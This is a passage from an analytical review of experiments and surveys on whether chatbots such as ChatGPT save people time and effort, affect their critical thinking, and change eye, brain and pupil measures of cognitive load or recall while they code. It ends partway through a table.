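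On one logic problem, people who used AI took 111 seconds longer than those who worked alone, though people predicted that it would save them more than two minutes. The task gave an argument about rain, sunshine and a rainbow, and asked for one of the same form about a pot of water on a stove. A good answer would be that if there is water in the pot and the pot is on the stove, the water gets heated; the water is not heated; so there is no water in the pot or the pot is not on the stove. GPT-4o tended to give long answers in formal notation, and people spent 114 seconds more on the reply than on the prompt. One person asked it to simplify its answer. A newer model might explain the argument better, but a faster one could save only the 3 seconds people spent waiting for the reply.

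All the tasks took less than five minutes to do alone, which limits how far the result generalises. A minute and a half of prompting and reading is longer than a one-minute task itself, but adds little to a two-hour one. Longer or more complex work does not always benefit more, however. In a randomised experiment, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) found that product managers saved time on the less complex design tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one and had no significant saving overall.

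### What the lower effort ratings show

People who used AI rated their workload 0.61 points lower on a 7-point scale, averaged across five questions from the NASA-TLX. The drop was significant on 15 of the 24 tasks, whereas AI saved time on three. Workload ratings were only weakly related to how long a task took (a correlation of 0.26).

Yu and colleagues suggest that people wrongly assume using AI is quick because typing a request and waiting feels easy. This is plausible, but they did not ask anyone how long the tasks had felt. The larger project gives the idea some support. People assigned to do two tasks with AI became more inclined to think AI was faster than people who had done the tasks alone. They also chose AI for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for the other group. So this brief experience did not correct the mistake, at least within one session.

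People underestimated how long using AI would take, but not how much effort it would require. In the larger project, they predicted that effort almost exactly (1.76 points against an actual 1.74) but expected working alone to be harder than it was (2.66 against 2.36). Overestimating the effort of working alone resembles the error in the reminder experiments, where people underrated their own memory.

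There are three reasons for caution about the main study. First, the researchers excluded answers that were wrong, careless or off-topic, which made up 6.3% of answers from people working alone and 4.0% from people using AI. This hides a small advantage of AI, since fewer of its users' answers were rejected, but it can hardly have hidden a large time saving. Redoing every rejected answer, at the average times from the larger project, would add an average of about 6 seconds per task for people working alone and 4 seconds for people using AI. The exclusions matter more for over-reliance, because without the wrong answers, the times and ratings cannot show whether people accepted GPT-4o's mistakes.

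Second, the ratings measure only felt effort. Some of the drop may reflect people's expectations of AI, or changes in how rushed, successful or stressed they felt.

Third, people in the AI group used GPT-4o in very different ways. One participant wrote a summary of the article and asked GPT-4o only to expand it, so most of the thinking was already done. Others asked for reasons on both sides of a moral dilemma and made the decision themselves. The average drop in workload therefore covers both people who handed over the whole task and people who handed over very little.

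### When people choose whether to use AI

In another study from the larger project, people chose for each task whether to use AI. They used it on 47% of tasks, although a separate group said they would prefer it on only 33%. On five tasks where hardly anyone said they would want AI, including adding 27 and 56, between 21% and 54% of people used it. The chat window on the page may have made AI more tempting than it seemed to people who only imagined the choice.

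Giving people the choice also reversed the result for effort.

| Average effort rating, out of 7 | Worked alone | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned people at random | 2.36 | 1.74 |
| People chose for themselves | 1.99 | 2.11 |

When people were randomly assigned to use AI or work alone, the AI users reported less effort. When people chose for themselves, the AI users reported slightly more. This is probably because people used AI for tasks they found difficult and worked alone on those they found easy, so the two groups were no longer comparable.

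Yu and colleagues take the second row as a sign that AI saved no effort, which is partly why they call people's use of it inefficient. The first row is better evidence, and it suggests that AI did save effort. Someone who dislikes effort could reasonably use AI even if it saves no time, because effort and time both count in that decision.

### Three surveys on critical thinking

Surveys have the same problem as the second row of the table, because respondents choose how much to use AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three occasions when they had used it, which gave 936 usable examples. Respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of these examples. They also said that AI had reduced the effort of thinking in most of them, from 55% for evaluating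 and checking to 79% for understanding and organising ideas.

People reported thinking critically less often when they were confident that AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, so a worker's 60% chance of doing so would fall to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

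The type of task could explain this pattern without any effect of confidence. A worker who asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar in an email has good reason to trust it and little to check. This explanation fits the finding that people's general trust in AI did not predict whether they thought critically, although the ratings for each task may have absorbed the effect of general trust. Some respondents also seemed to confuse less effort with less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the answer. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

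Press coverage was less careful. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) presented the association as a decline in ability, but the survey did not test anyone's skills and questioned each person only once. The article's quotation about "atrophied" workers comes from the paper's introduction, where it summarises a 1983 argument about automation.

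The survey is more useful for explaining why people do or don't check AI's work. Forty-four people said they lacked time to check, including a sales representative with a daily quota, and 58 described difficulty judging the answers, for example because they did not know the subject. Others found that AI shifted their effort to other tasks. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for relevant laws, for example, had to spend time verifying them because it made things up.

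Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, reports a negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking among 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media. But he measured critical thinking through self-report rather than a test, using eight questions about habits and confidence, such as how often people compare sources and how well they think they can spot fake news. The question about how often people used AI gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so it covers much more than chatbots. The questions about offloading mostly concerned search engines and phones.

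The article's numbers are also inconsistent. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 and another gives −0.68. Gerlich cites a third table as evidence that critical thinking differed with AI use, but that table has no row for AI use. In *Correction*, published in September 2025, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated the third one and said that the conclusions were unaffected. The replacement covers how often people do things like reading, debating and solving puzzles, but its figures for education are still identical to those in the third table. The published counts of answers fit the question about reading and puzzles, so the third table is probably mislabelled. The data may well show a negative correlation, but its size is unclear.

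In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used better-tested questionnaires to survey 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection (a standardised coefficient of −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21). The first coefficient means that a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average tended to be 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. The smallest result contains a reporting error. Its confidence interval is given as 0.09 to 0.34, which excludes the estimate, presumably because the minus signs are missing.

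Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, but they also write of the "effects" of AI and propose a "cognitive debt cycle" in which using AI weakens the habits needed to use it well. Their statistical model does not test whether AI use affects thinking habits or the reverse. They chose the first direction before fitting the model, and a good fit does not show that they chose correctly. Students who never enjoyed puzzling things out may simply use AI more.

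### Why the surveys cannot show that AI was the cause

Besides reverse causation, a third factor can produce the whole association. In Gerlich's sample, younger people used AI more and had lower critical-thinking scores. Suppose that AI has no effect, and that 100 younger people average 3 points and 100 older people average 5. If 80 of the younger and 20 of the older people use AI heavily, heavy users average 3.4 points and light users 4.6. Researchers can adjust for age, as Gerlich did in one analysis, but not for things they did not measure, such as how demanding a person's job is or how much a student cares about a course.

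Self-reports add another problem, because the same person rates both their AI use and their thinking. Someone who worries about relying on AI may remember using it often and judge their own thinking harshly, while someone who is proud of their judgement may do the reverse. Choudhuri and colleagues tested for a single general factor behind the answers and found that it explained only 27% of the variation. This makes a strong bias of this kind less likely, but it doesn't show whether students who say they reflect more actually do.

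The agreement between the three surveys is weaker evidence than it looks. All three questioned people once, relied on self-reports and let respondents choose whether to use AI, so the same biases could have pushed their results in the same direction.

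## Coding with and without ChatGPT: brain waves, blinks and gaze

Burelli and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the surveys by deciding when students used AI. They also recorded both bodily signals and self-reports. They tested 34 computer science students in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen between September 2025 and March 2026. Each student did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with GPT-4o mini in a chat window and one without. Most (82%) used AI tools every day, so few were learning to use a chatbot during the experiment.

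In one task, students wrote code that connects a phone to the user's preferred network. In the other, they programmed a shopping cart that checks stock and funds before a purchase. The instructions were mainly diagrams, which made it harder to paste the whole task into the chat.

### A crossover with two sets of equipment

In Burelli and colleagues' crossover design, every student went through both conditions, in one of four randomly assigned sequences.

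| First task | Second task |
|---|---|
| Phone connection with ChatGPT | Shopping cart alone |
| Shopping cart with ChatGPT | Phone connection alone |
| Phone connection alone | Shopping cart with ChatGPT |
| Shopping cart alone | Phone connection with ChatGPT |

On average, the four sequences balance out the effects of practice, tiredness and any difference in difficulty between the two programs. Students rated the workload of the two programs about equally.

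Both laboratories used the same eye tracker. The Bari team also used a wireless headset with 8 electrodes and a wristband that measured heartbeat and sweat. The Copenhagen team used a cap with 64 electrodes but could not get a wristband, so all the heart and skin results come from the 34 students in Bari. The researchers calculated frontal theta from 2 electrodes in Bari and 15 in Copenhagen. Bari's two sit well to the left and right of the head's midline, although the researchers describe all of these electrodes as lying near it, where theta is most informative about workload.

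The registered plan included the laboratory as a factor in the analysis, but the researchers left it out because their model already gave each student a separate average level. Those averages absorb any constant difference between laboratories, such as one headset giving higher readings for everyone, but they don't correct for a headset that is worse at detecting a change. The published analysis does not show whether the effect of ChatGPT was similar in both laboratories.

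### Two differences among ten measures

The researchers predicted a direction for seven of their ten measures. The table shows each prediction and the estimated difference between students with ChatGPT and students without it. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The measures have different units, so the sizes of the differences can't be compared between rows.

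| Measure | Prediction with ChatGPT | Difference in first task | Difference in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta/alpha ratio | Lower | −1.16* | +0.15 |
| Beta waves (13 to 30 cycles a second), linked to stress | Lower | +3.19 | −1.96 |
| RMSSD | Higher | +15.75 | +4.26 |
| LF/HF ratio | Lower | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| Skin conductance level | Lower | +0.17 | +6.20 |
| Number of skin conductance peaks | None | −2.39 | −3.40 |
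| Size of skin conductance peaks | None | +1.01 | −6.19 |
| Duration of fixations | Shorter | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Number of fixations | None | +4.50 | −13.99 |
| Blink rate | Higher | +0.09 | +1.76* |

In the first task, the theta/alpha ratio was lower with ChatGPT (corrected *p* = .04). In the second task, the ratio hardly differed, but students with ChatGPT blinked more (corrected *p* below .01). The difference was about 1.8 blinks, probably per minute, since the study used 60-second windows. Fixations, heart rhythm and skin conductance did not differ significantly in either task.

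Burelli and colleagues interpret both differences as signs that students thought less hard when ChatGPT did part of the work. They conclude that programming with AI is a distinct mental activity, not just a faster version of programming alone. This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because only two of the ten measures differed, each in only one task.

The size of the brain-wave difference is also hard to judge. The researchers adjusted the EEG data to a 30-second rest period and do not report the average ratio in either condition. In a model of both tasks, the condition, the order and their interaction together explained 2% of the variation in the theta/alpha ratio. Adding the differences between students raised the figure to 24%. For every other signal in the main analysis, the condition and order also explained less than 10%. With percentages this low, one minute's reading is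 almost no help in telling whether a student had ChatGPT, but single-minute readings are noisy, so there could still be a useful difference in a student's average.

### What the overall coefficient measures

The researchers also report that the theta/alpha ratio was 1.11 lower with AI across the full sample (corrected *p* = .01). That description is misleading, as their model shows. Leaving out random noise, they modelled each signal as

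$$\text{signal} = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 S + b_3 (A \times S) + u$$

where *A* is 1 with ChatGPT and 0 without it, *S* is 1 in the second task and 0 in the first, and *u* is how far a student's usual level lies from the average. In the first task *S* is 0, so *b*<sub>1</sub> is the difference ChatGPT made in that task alone. In the second task, the difference is *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>.

Burelli and colleagues estimated *b*<sub>1</sub> as −1.11 and *b*<sub>3</sub> as +1.27 for the theta/alpha ratio. The −1.11 applies only to the first task. The difference in the second task is the sum of the two estimates, +0.16, which is almost the same as the +0.15 they found when they analysed that task separately. The average difference over both tasks is about −0.5.

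The comparisons within one task also lose the main advantage of a crossover, which is that each group can be compared with itself. In the second task, different students worked with and without ChatGPT, so a difference between them could come from the students and not from ChatGPT. Adding up the published coefficients makes it possible to compare each group with itself. The levels below are relative to the first task without ChatGPT, which counts as zero.

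| Signal | When the group had ChatGPT | Level alone | Level with ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta/alpha ratio | First task | −1.03 | −1.11 | −0.08 |
| Theta/alpha ratio | Second task | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Blink rate | First task | −0.81 | +0.04 | +0.85 |
| Blink rate | Second task | 0 | +0.91 | +0.91 |

The theta/alpha ratio fell with ChatGPT among students who used it for the second task and barely changed among those who used it for the first. Perhaps ChatGPT and practice each lower the ratio by 0.4 or 0.5, so the two reductions would add up when ChatGPT came second and cancel out when it came first. But the ratio was similar in three of the four cases and higher only when students did the first task without ChatGPT. Students who had to start without help may have been unusually alert or tense. These four numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is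 right.

### Whether the blink result holds up

The blink result looks fragile in the published analysis. Burelli and colleagues found the difference only in the second task, but the model of both tasks gives no good evidence that ChatGPT affected blinking more in that task than in the first. The coefficient for ChatGPT is close to zero (0.04), and the interaction between ChatGPT and task order is not significant (corrected *p* = .24).

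However, the coefficient of 0.04 again describes only the first task. Students in both groups blinked about 0.9 times a minute more with ChatGPT than without it. The group that had ChatGPT second also blinked about 0.8 times a minute more than the other group, on average across both tasks. In the second task, that group had ChatGPT, so the two differences added up to about 1.7 blinks a minute. In the first task, it worked without ChatGPT, so the differences almost cancelled out.

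A crossover cannot fully distinguish a chance difference between groups from an effect that depends on the order of conditions. But blink rates vary a lot between people, so a gap of 0.8 between two groups of about 30 would not be surprising. It is therefore likely that +1.76 is about twice the effect of ChatGPT and that +0.09 hides that effect.

Burelli and colleagues did not test the change of about 0.9 blinks. A simple test would subtract each student's average blink rate when coding alone from their average rate with ChatGPT, then check whether the 60 differences average more than zero. This would avoid treating overlapping windows as separate evidence. The researchers have published the measurements, so others could run this test.

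The second-task difference in blinking was no longer significant when the researchers added the students' level of education to the model (corrected *p* = .25). This is weaker evidence against the difference than it seems, because the coefficient for ChatGPT in that model, 1.41, applies only to the 28 undergraduates, so the test was based on fewer people. The same model implies a difference of 1.93 for the 32 graduate students, so the effect did not shrink much.

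Burelli and colleagues used that model to test whether more senior students respond differently to AI, and found no sign that they do. When the model covered both tasks, the estimated difference in the theta/alpha ratio was −1.16 for undergraduates and −1.06 for graduate students. The estimates for single tasks are much less stable. In the first task, they were −2.30 for undergraduates and −0.15 for graduate students. In the second, they were +1.11 and −0.72. Each single-task estimate compares groups of roughly 15 people, so these estimates probably reflect who happened to be in each group. All the participants were students, so the result does not show how professionals respond.

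A more serious problem is that blink rate, one of the two main results, was not in the registered plan. The researchers had committed to measuring scan path length, the total distance the gaze travels, and to exploring how long students looked at each area of the screen and how often they moved between areas. In the appendix, they explain that they replaced these measures with a smaller set focused on cognitive load, and added blink rate because it is an established sign of load when people read code. That is a reasonable motive, but they do not say whether they made the change before seeing the data, so the blink-rate result lacks the protection that registration gives.

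Unlike a count of all fixations on the screen, the dropped measures could also have shown whether students compared ChatGPT's code with the diagrams. These measures were time spent on the chat and glances back and forth between the code and the diagrams. Even if the blink result is correct, it does not show whether students blinked more because they had stopped checking or because the code needed less scrutiny.

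### How the signals relate to performance

No student wrote code that ran successfully against the researchers' tests, with or without ChatGPT, and everyone used the full 20 minutes. Completion time and the share of tests passed therefore couldn't distinguish the students' performance, which left only the third planned measure, a score given by hand. The researchers graded each part of a solution as wrong, partly right or right, and split the total scores into high and low at the median. Two graders agreed closely after a trial round, and one person then graded the rest.

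The researchers report 30 high and 30 low scores, although 60 students doing two tasks each should give 120. They do not directly compare scores with and without ChatGPT, and their other models show no clear advantage for either condition. They also do not report whether students rated their workload lower with ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether the drop in felt effort that Yu and colleagues found in everyday tasks also occurs in programming.

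Among the Bari students, skin conductance was related to performance only when they worked alone. The table shows how the odds of a high score changed with each one-unit rise in a measure between the second and fifth minutes of a task.

| Rise of one unit in | Odds of a high score, alone | Odds of a high score, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | 15% higher | 2% lower |
| Size of skin conductance peaks | 11% lower | 1% lower |

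Only the results for students working alone were significant. The link with skin conductance level also appeared halfway through the task. In the last three minutes, the two conditions no longer differed significantly. Burelli and colleagues suggest that a student's own arousal matters less to the result when ChatGPT does part of the work. This is plausible, but it is based on 34 students, and skin conductance was one of several signals they tested in three periods of the task.

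Halfway through the task, students who blinked more tended to do better when working alone (45% higher odds of a high score for each extra blink a minute) but worse when using ChatGPT (24% lower odds). If more blinking means less effort, the better students working alone put in less effort, perhaps because they found the task easier. With ChatGPT, frequent blinking may instead mean that a student had stopped following the code. Blink rate would then mean different things in the two conditions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to monitor programmers.

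Of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings, only physical demand had a significantly different relation to performance in the two conditions. When students worked alone, a high physical demand rating went with about a tenth of the odds of a high score, which would turn a 50% chance into about 8%. With ChatGPT, there was no relation. This result is hard to interpret because it is not obvious what physical demand means to someone typing at a desk. Variational inference, the method used to fit these models, also tends to understate uncertainty, so the very small *p* value deserves some scepticism.

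Students who reported more effort tended to score lower in both conditions, and those who thought they had done well tended to score higher. There was no clear sign that ChatGPT made them worse at judging their own work. Ratings of mental demand, the item closest to cognitive load, were not related to performance in either condition.

### When people know they are checking AI's code

The students in Bari and Copenhagen could use ChatGPT to write code, explain it or look for mistakes. Two years earlier, in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had looked only at how people check and repair code. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing errors, such as a lion with feathers in a program about zoo animals. An early version of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the editor,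 had made the errors.

The researchers told 14 randomly chosen people that Copilot had written the code. They did not tell the other 14 who wrote it, and 11 of those did not realise that it came from AI. Everyone could use Copilot to repair the code.

| Average result | Told that AI wrote the code | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 58% | 45% |
| Effort rating | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Total fixation time per task, seconds | 254 | 207 |
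| Average fixation, seconds | 0.49 | 0.44 |

People who knew where the code came from worked harder, fixed more errors and spent less time reading the original instructions (49 seconds against 67) than those who did not. Some of them said in interviews that they would look more closely at the logic of AI-generated code because they trusted the AI to get the syntax right. But the evidence is tentative. The groups were small, the first three differences in the table had *p* values between .04 and .05, and the difference in average fixation was not significant at the usual threshold. Tang and colleagues also tested many measures without reporting a correction for multiple comparisons.

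*GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) cites this study as an example of automation bias. That is hard to reconcile with the design, because most people who were not told about Copilot did not know that a machine had written the code, so they could not have favoured it for that reason. It is more likely that the people who did know were suspicious and looked harder.

Tang and colleagues compared people who all had to check AI-written code, so their result is compatible with effort being lower with ChatGPT than without it. But it shows how an average over a whole task can mislead. A student's effort may fall while ChatGPT writes a function and rise while the student looks for mistakes in it, and these changes can cancel out over 20 minutes. Burelli and colleagues marked when students used the chat or read the diagrams, but did not report how the signals differed between those activities.

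## ChatGPT or web search: pupils, effort ratings and recall two days later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, set easier problems than Burelli and colleagues had and added a memory quiz. None of the students' programs in the earlier study ran, so Burelli and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT had helped. Bergh and Vassar gave 59 first-year computer science students at one Australian university 30 minutes to complete three short C programs in order of difficulty. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, while the other could use Google with its AI summaries switched off and the main AI sites blocked.

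The analysis covers 55 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 with Google. Bergh and Vassar excluded one student who had ChatGPT but never used it, and three who never reached the last problem. One of those three had asked ChatGPT for hints instead of solutions, and the conversation kept repeating itself until time ran out. Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but losing one or two students per group could change an average recall score by only a few points.

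| Average result | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |
| Minutes spent on the three problems | 16.4 | 24.1 |

The first four differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers did not test the difference in time.

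The recall quiz had ten open questions, some about general programming and some about details of the code the students had just submitted, which they could no longer see. Three markers scored every answer without knowing which tool the student had used, and their scores agreed closely. The gap between the groups was about as large after two days as at the start, so Bergh and Vassar conclude that ChatGPT users had taken in less rather than forgotten faster. Their interpretation is the natural one, but both quizzes used the same questions. Answering a question helps people remember the answer, so the second quiz partly tested memory of the first.

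For the first question, students had to write out a line of their own code. Straight afterwards, 85% of the Google group and 48% of the ChatGPT group got it right. Two days later, those shares had fallen to 65% and 45%. The share who could not recall any line stayed at 4% in the Google group but rose from 24% to 41% in the ChatGPT group. One question and 55 people are too few to show which group forgot more.

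### Whose code it was

Fifteen of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The ChatGPT group's averages combine both. If the 14 who wrote their own code remembered as much as the Google group, the other 15 must have averaged about 30% on the first quiz. Bergh and Vassar do not report separate scores for the two subgroups. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so a difference between the subgroups could also reflect ability or interest.

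To measure ownership, Bergh and Vassar asked students to give the percentage of the code that was theirs, rate statements such as "This is MY code", and say how they would credit authorship if they published it. Two ChatGPT users (7%) would have named themselves as sole developer, compared with half of the Google group. Eleven ChatGPT users (38%) would have credited ChatGPT as an equal or main developer, and nobody gave Google that much credit.

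Bergh and Vassar treat low ownership and low recall as two signs of the same disengagement. But a student who pasted in a problem and submitted ChatGPT's reply is being accurate if she says that little of the code is hers. The percentages also varied widely among ChatGPT users (standard deviation 39 points), as one would expect if some had written most of their code and others almost none. The percentage question therefore measures who wrote the code at least as much as how engaged students felt. Low ownership would be better evidence of disengagement if students who claimed less of the code also remembered less of it than others who had used ChatGPT in the same way.

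### Effort ratings and pupils moved in opposite directions

After each problem, students rated their mental effort and the problem's difficulty from 1 to 9. An eye tracker recorded their pupils throughout. To limit the influence of light, the researchers kept the room lighting and monitor brightness constant and gave both groups the same layout, with the programming page on the left and a tool with a light background on the right. However, they could not control the colours of websites reached through Google.

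Students copied out sample code for five minutes as a baseline. The table shows the later results. The ratings and pupil changes for the three problems are sums of coefficients from the researchers' models.

| | Copying | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated effort, ChatGPT | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Rated effort, Google | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Pupil change from copying, ChatGPT, mm | 0 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
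| Pupil change from copying, Google, mm | 0 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

Rated effort rose by about 1.1 points with ChatGPT and 2.3 points with Google. The difference between these increases was the only significant result among four planned tests of workload, and only narrowly. The Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of four *p* values by four, raised it from .012 to .047. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* reports an earlier experiment that fits this direction. People doing online research reported less cognitive load with ChatGPT than with a search engine, but engaged with the material in less depth.

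Bergh and Vassar argue that ChatGPT users noticed the problems getting harder but did not work correspondingly harder, since difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence that they noticed is weaker than it sounds, because difficulty ratings also rose about 0.6 points more in the Google group, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to about 1.5. ChatGPT may have made the problems seem easier as well as less effortful.

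The pupil data do not support a difference in effort. In the planned test, the researchers compared how pupil size changed over the three problems in the two groups and found no significant difference (*p* = .103 before correction). They then compared the groups on individual problems, in what they label an exploratory analysis, and found one difference, of 0.04 mm on the hardest problem (*p* = .039). This was one of two such comparisons for pupils, and correcting for just those two would raise *p* to about .08.

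They also describe this result as smaller pupils in the ChatGPT group on the third problem, but their own model puts both groups at −0.13 mm relative to baseline. Since the first problem, pupils had shrunk by 0.09 mm with ChatGPT and 0.05 mm with Google, and the 0.04 mm is the difference between those changes. The Google group's pupils shrank less because they started smaller, and that starting difference could easily be chance. On the first two problems, ChatGPT users had slightly wider pupils relative to baseline.

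The difference is also small. In *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking* (2024), people's pupils were an estimated 0.24 mm wider when they did three tasks at once than when they did two, and 0.44 mm wider with four. In Bergh and Vassar's model, a given student's pupils typically varied by about 0.04 mm from problem to problem for no identified reason.

### Why pupils shrank as the work got harder

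In Bergh and Vassar's study, both groups' pupils shrank significantly after the first problem, while their effort ratings went up. *RTMS* (2026), a paper on a system that helps students debug programs, states the usual rule that pupils reliably widen as mental demands increase. By that rule, the smaller pupils would mean that students worked less on the later problems, even though they rated those problems as taking more effort.

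The negative values probably reflect the active baseline, because about half the students rated copying code at least as effortful as the first problem. But the baseline cannot explain why pupils kept shrinking from the first problem to the later ones, because all three were compared with the same copying task. The shrinking probably occurred because pupils respond to mental work on two timescales. *Tracking Self-Control* explains that a burst of effort briefly widens the pupil, but fatigue narrows it, and the prospect of a reward can reverse the narrowing. In *Individualized Cognitive Effort to Failure Does Not Affect Subsequent Strenuous Physical Performance*, people's pupils shrank as they kept up a demanding mental task until they failed at it. *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue* reports that pupils shrank over a session but were wider during the more motivating blocks.

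Bergh and Vassar gave everyone the problems in the same order, so the hardest always came last, and they took the baseline only once, at the start. Their pupil measurements therefore mix the response to each problem with any drift since the baseline. If *r* is the response, *d* the shrinkage per minute and *t* the minutes that have passed, then

$$\Delta P = r - d\,t$$

The drift would also affect the groups differently, because the Google group worked more slowly. Based on average times, the middle of the third problem came about 13 minutes into the work with ChatGPT and 18 minutes with Google. If pupils shrank by 0.01 mm a minute, removing that drift would turn the fall between the first and third problems into a rise of about 0.02 mm with ChatGPT and 0.11 mm with Google, in line with the effort ratings. But nobody measured the drift, and a different rate would change these figures. Repeating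 the copying task between problems would have measured it, as Bergh and Vassar suggest for future work.

Wider pupils are most reliable as a sign of more effort when measured over seconds, in steady light, with easy and hard items mixed together. Averages over several minutes of continuous work are unreliable. Working with an AI may also change a person's arousal. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that people's pupils tended to be wider in teams that included an AI than in all-human teams, but responded less as the task became harder. The researchers suggest that these people may have been overstimulated or have disengaged, which are nearly opposite explanations.

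### Missing recordings

Bergh and Vassar had usable measurements of pupil change for 118 of a possible 165 problems, from 44 students. They accepted a recording if the eye tracker had captured fixations for at least 20% of the time, so some of the averages may reflect only a small part of the work. They also excluded the three problems that students finished in less than a minute, all in the ChatGPT group. Students who finish a programming problem that quickly have probably handed over nearly all of it, so the pupil analysis leaves out some of the clearest cases of offloading.

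The heart data are much worse. Students wore a consumer heart-rate sensor on the upper arm, and typing probably disturbed it. Only 13 baseline recordings (25%) and 31% to 36% of the recordings for each problem were usable. The analysis of heart-rate variability used 53 recordings from 24 students and found no difference between the groups (*p* = .85). With so little data, this result is very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT changed the students' effort, as Bergh and Vassar acknowledge.

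A different measure suggests that an assistant can take up people's attention without their noticing. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and students pressed a button when they felt it. They responded 11.2% more slowly when they had Gemini, even after the researchers excluded periods of typing, yet they rated their workload about the same. They still responded 6.9% more slowly during the quiz that followed, when they no longer had Gemini.

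White and colleagues conclude that students misjudge how much effort using AI takes. But the students gave their ratings after the quiz, so they may have been partly rating the quiz. The result is compatible with the lower effort among Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users because the tasks differed. White's students had to understand existing code, so Gemini gave them a second text to read. Bergh and Vassar's students only had to submit a working program, which ChatGPT could write for them.

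### Less thinking or less time

The ChatGPT group may have recalled less because it spent less time on the problems (16.4 minutes, against 24.1 for the Google group), and people usually remember more of what they have spent longer on. Per minute, ChatGPT users scored slightly more on the first quiz (2.5 percentage points against 2.2), although this comparison favours them because students could answer some questions from what they already knew.

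The researchers chose not to adjust the recall scores for time because ChatGPT itself changed how long students took. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but it does not make students who took the same time comparable. A student who took 20 minutes with ChatGPT was slow for a ChatGPT user, while one who took 20 minutes with Google was fast for a Google user.

Suppose strong students recall 60% and weak students 46%, whichever tool they use. Strong students take 12 minutes with ChatGPT and 20 with Google, while weak students take 20 and 28. If the ChatGPT and Google groups are each half strong and half weak, both average 53%. But among students who took 20 minutes, all the ChatGPT users are weak and all the Google users are strong. Comparing only these students would make ChatGPT appear to lower recall by 14 points, even though the choice of tool has no effect on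 recall.

The unadjusted gap of 12 points is the right measure of how much less students remember if they do this kind of homework with ChatGPT and stop when they finish. It does not show why they remember less, since the extra minutes with Google may have helped because students saw the material for longer, because they were working out solutions, or both.

Data from outside the laboratory have the same limitation. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems, which are not. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25%, also relative to graph problems. Time and knowledge declined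 together, and the two figures come from separate sets of records that do not show which students used AI.

Two papers give some reason to doubt that time is all that matters. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use generative AI, web search or both. Web search took the longest, but students with both tools did best on a follow-up task. They still had those tools during the follow-up, so it measured assisted performance and not what they had learned. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) covers seven experiments with 10,462 people, who reported shallower knowledge after learning from AI summaries than from web searches, even when the core facts were the same. However, they may have spent different amounts of time on those facts.

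Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI did not reduce learning when students spent equal time on the task. They gave 210 US students up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it, with or without access to AI. The two groups spent almost exactly the same time. On a test without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.3 percentage points (0.25 standard deviations) higher. Contractor and Reyes estimate that about 40% of that gain came from cheating on the test, which was more common in the AI group. A week later, the advantage was 3.7 points.

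This fits the idea that Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users remembered less because they stopped sooner. It fits equally well with the idea that how people use AI matters, since Contractor and Reyes's students most often asked it to explain concepts. Those students were also trying to learn the topic, while Bergh and Vassar's were trying to finish some code.

Bergh and Vassar could start to separate the explanations with their existing data. Both groups spent almost the same time on the first problem (4.0 minutes with ChatGPT and 3.9 with Google). If ChatGPT users also did worse on quiz questions about that problem, a difference in average time could not be the reason.

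In a stronger test, researchers would assign both the tool and the time. The percentages below are the first-quiz results expected if only one explanation were true, starting from Bergh and Vassar's averages.

| Tool and time | Only time matters | Only the way of working matters |
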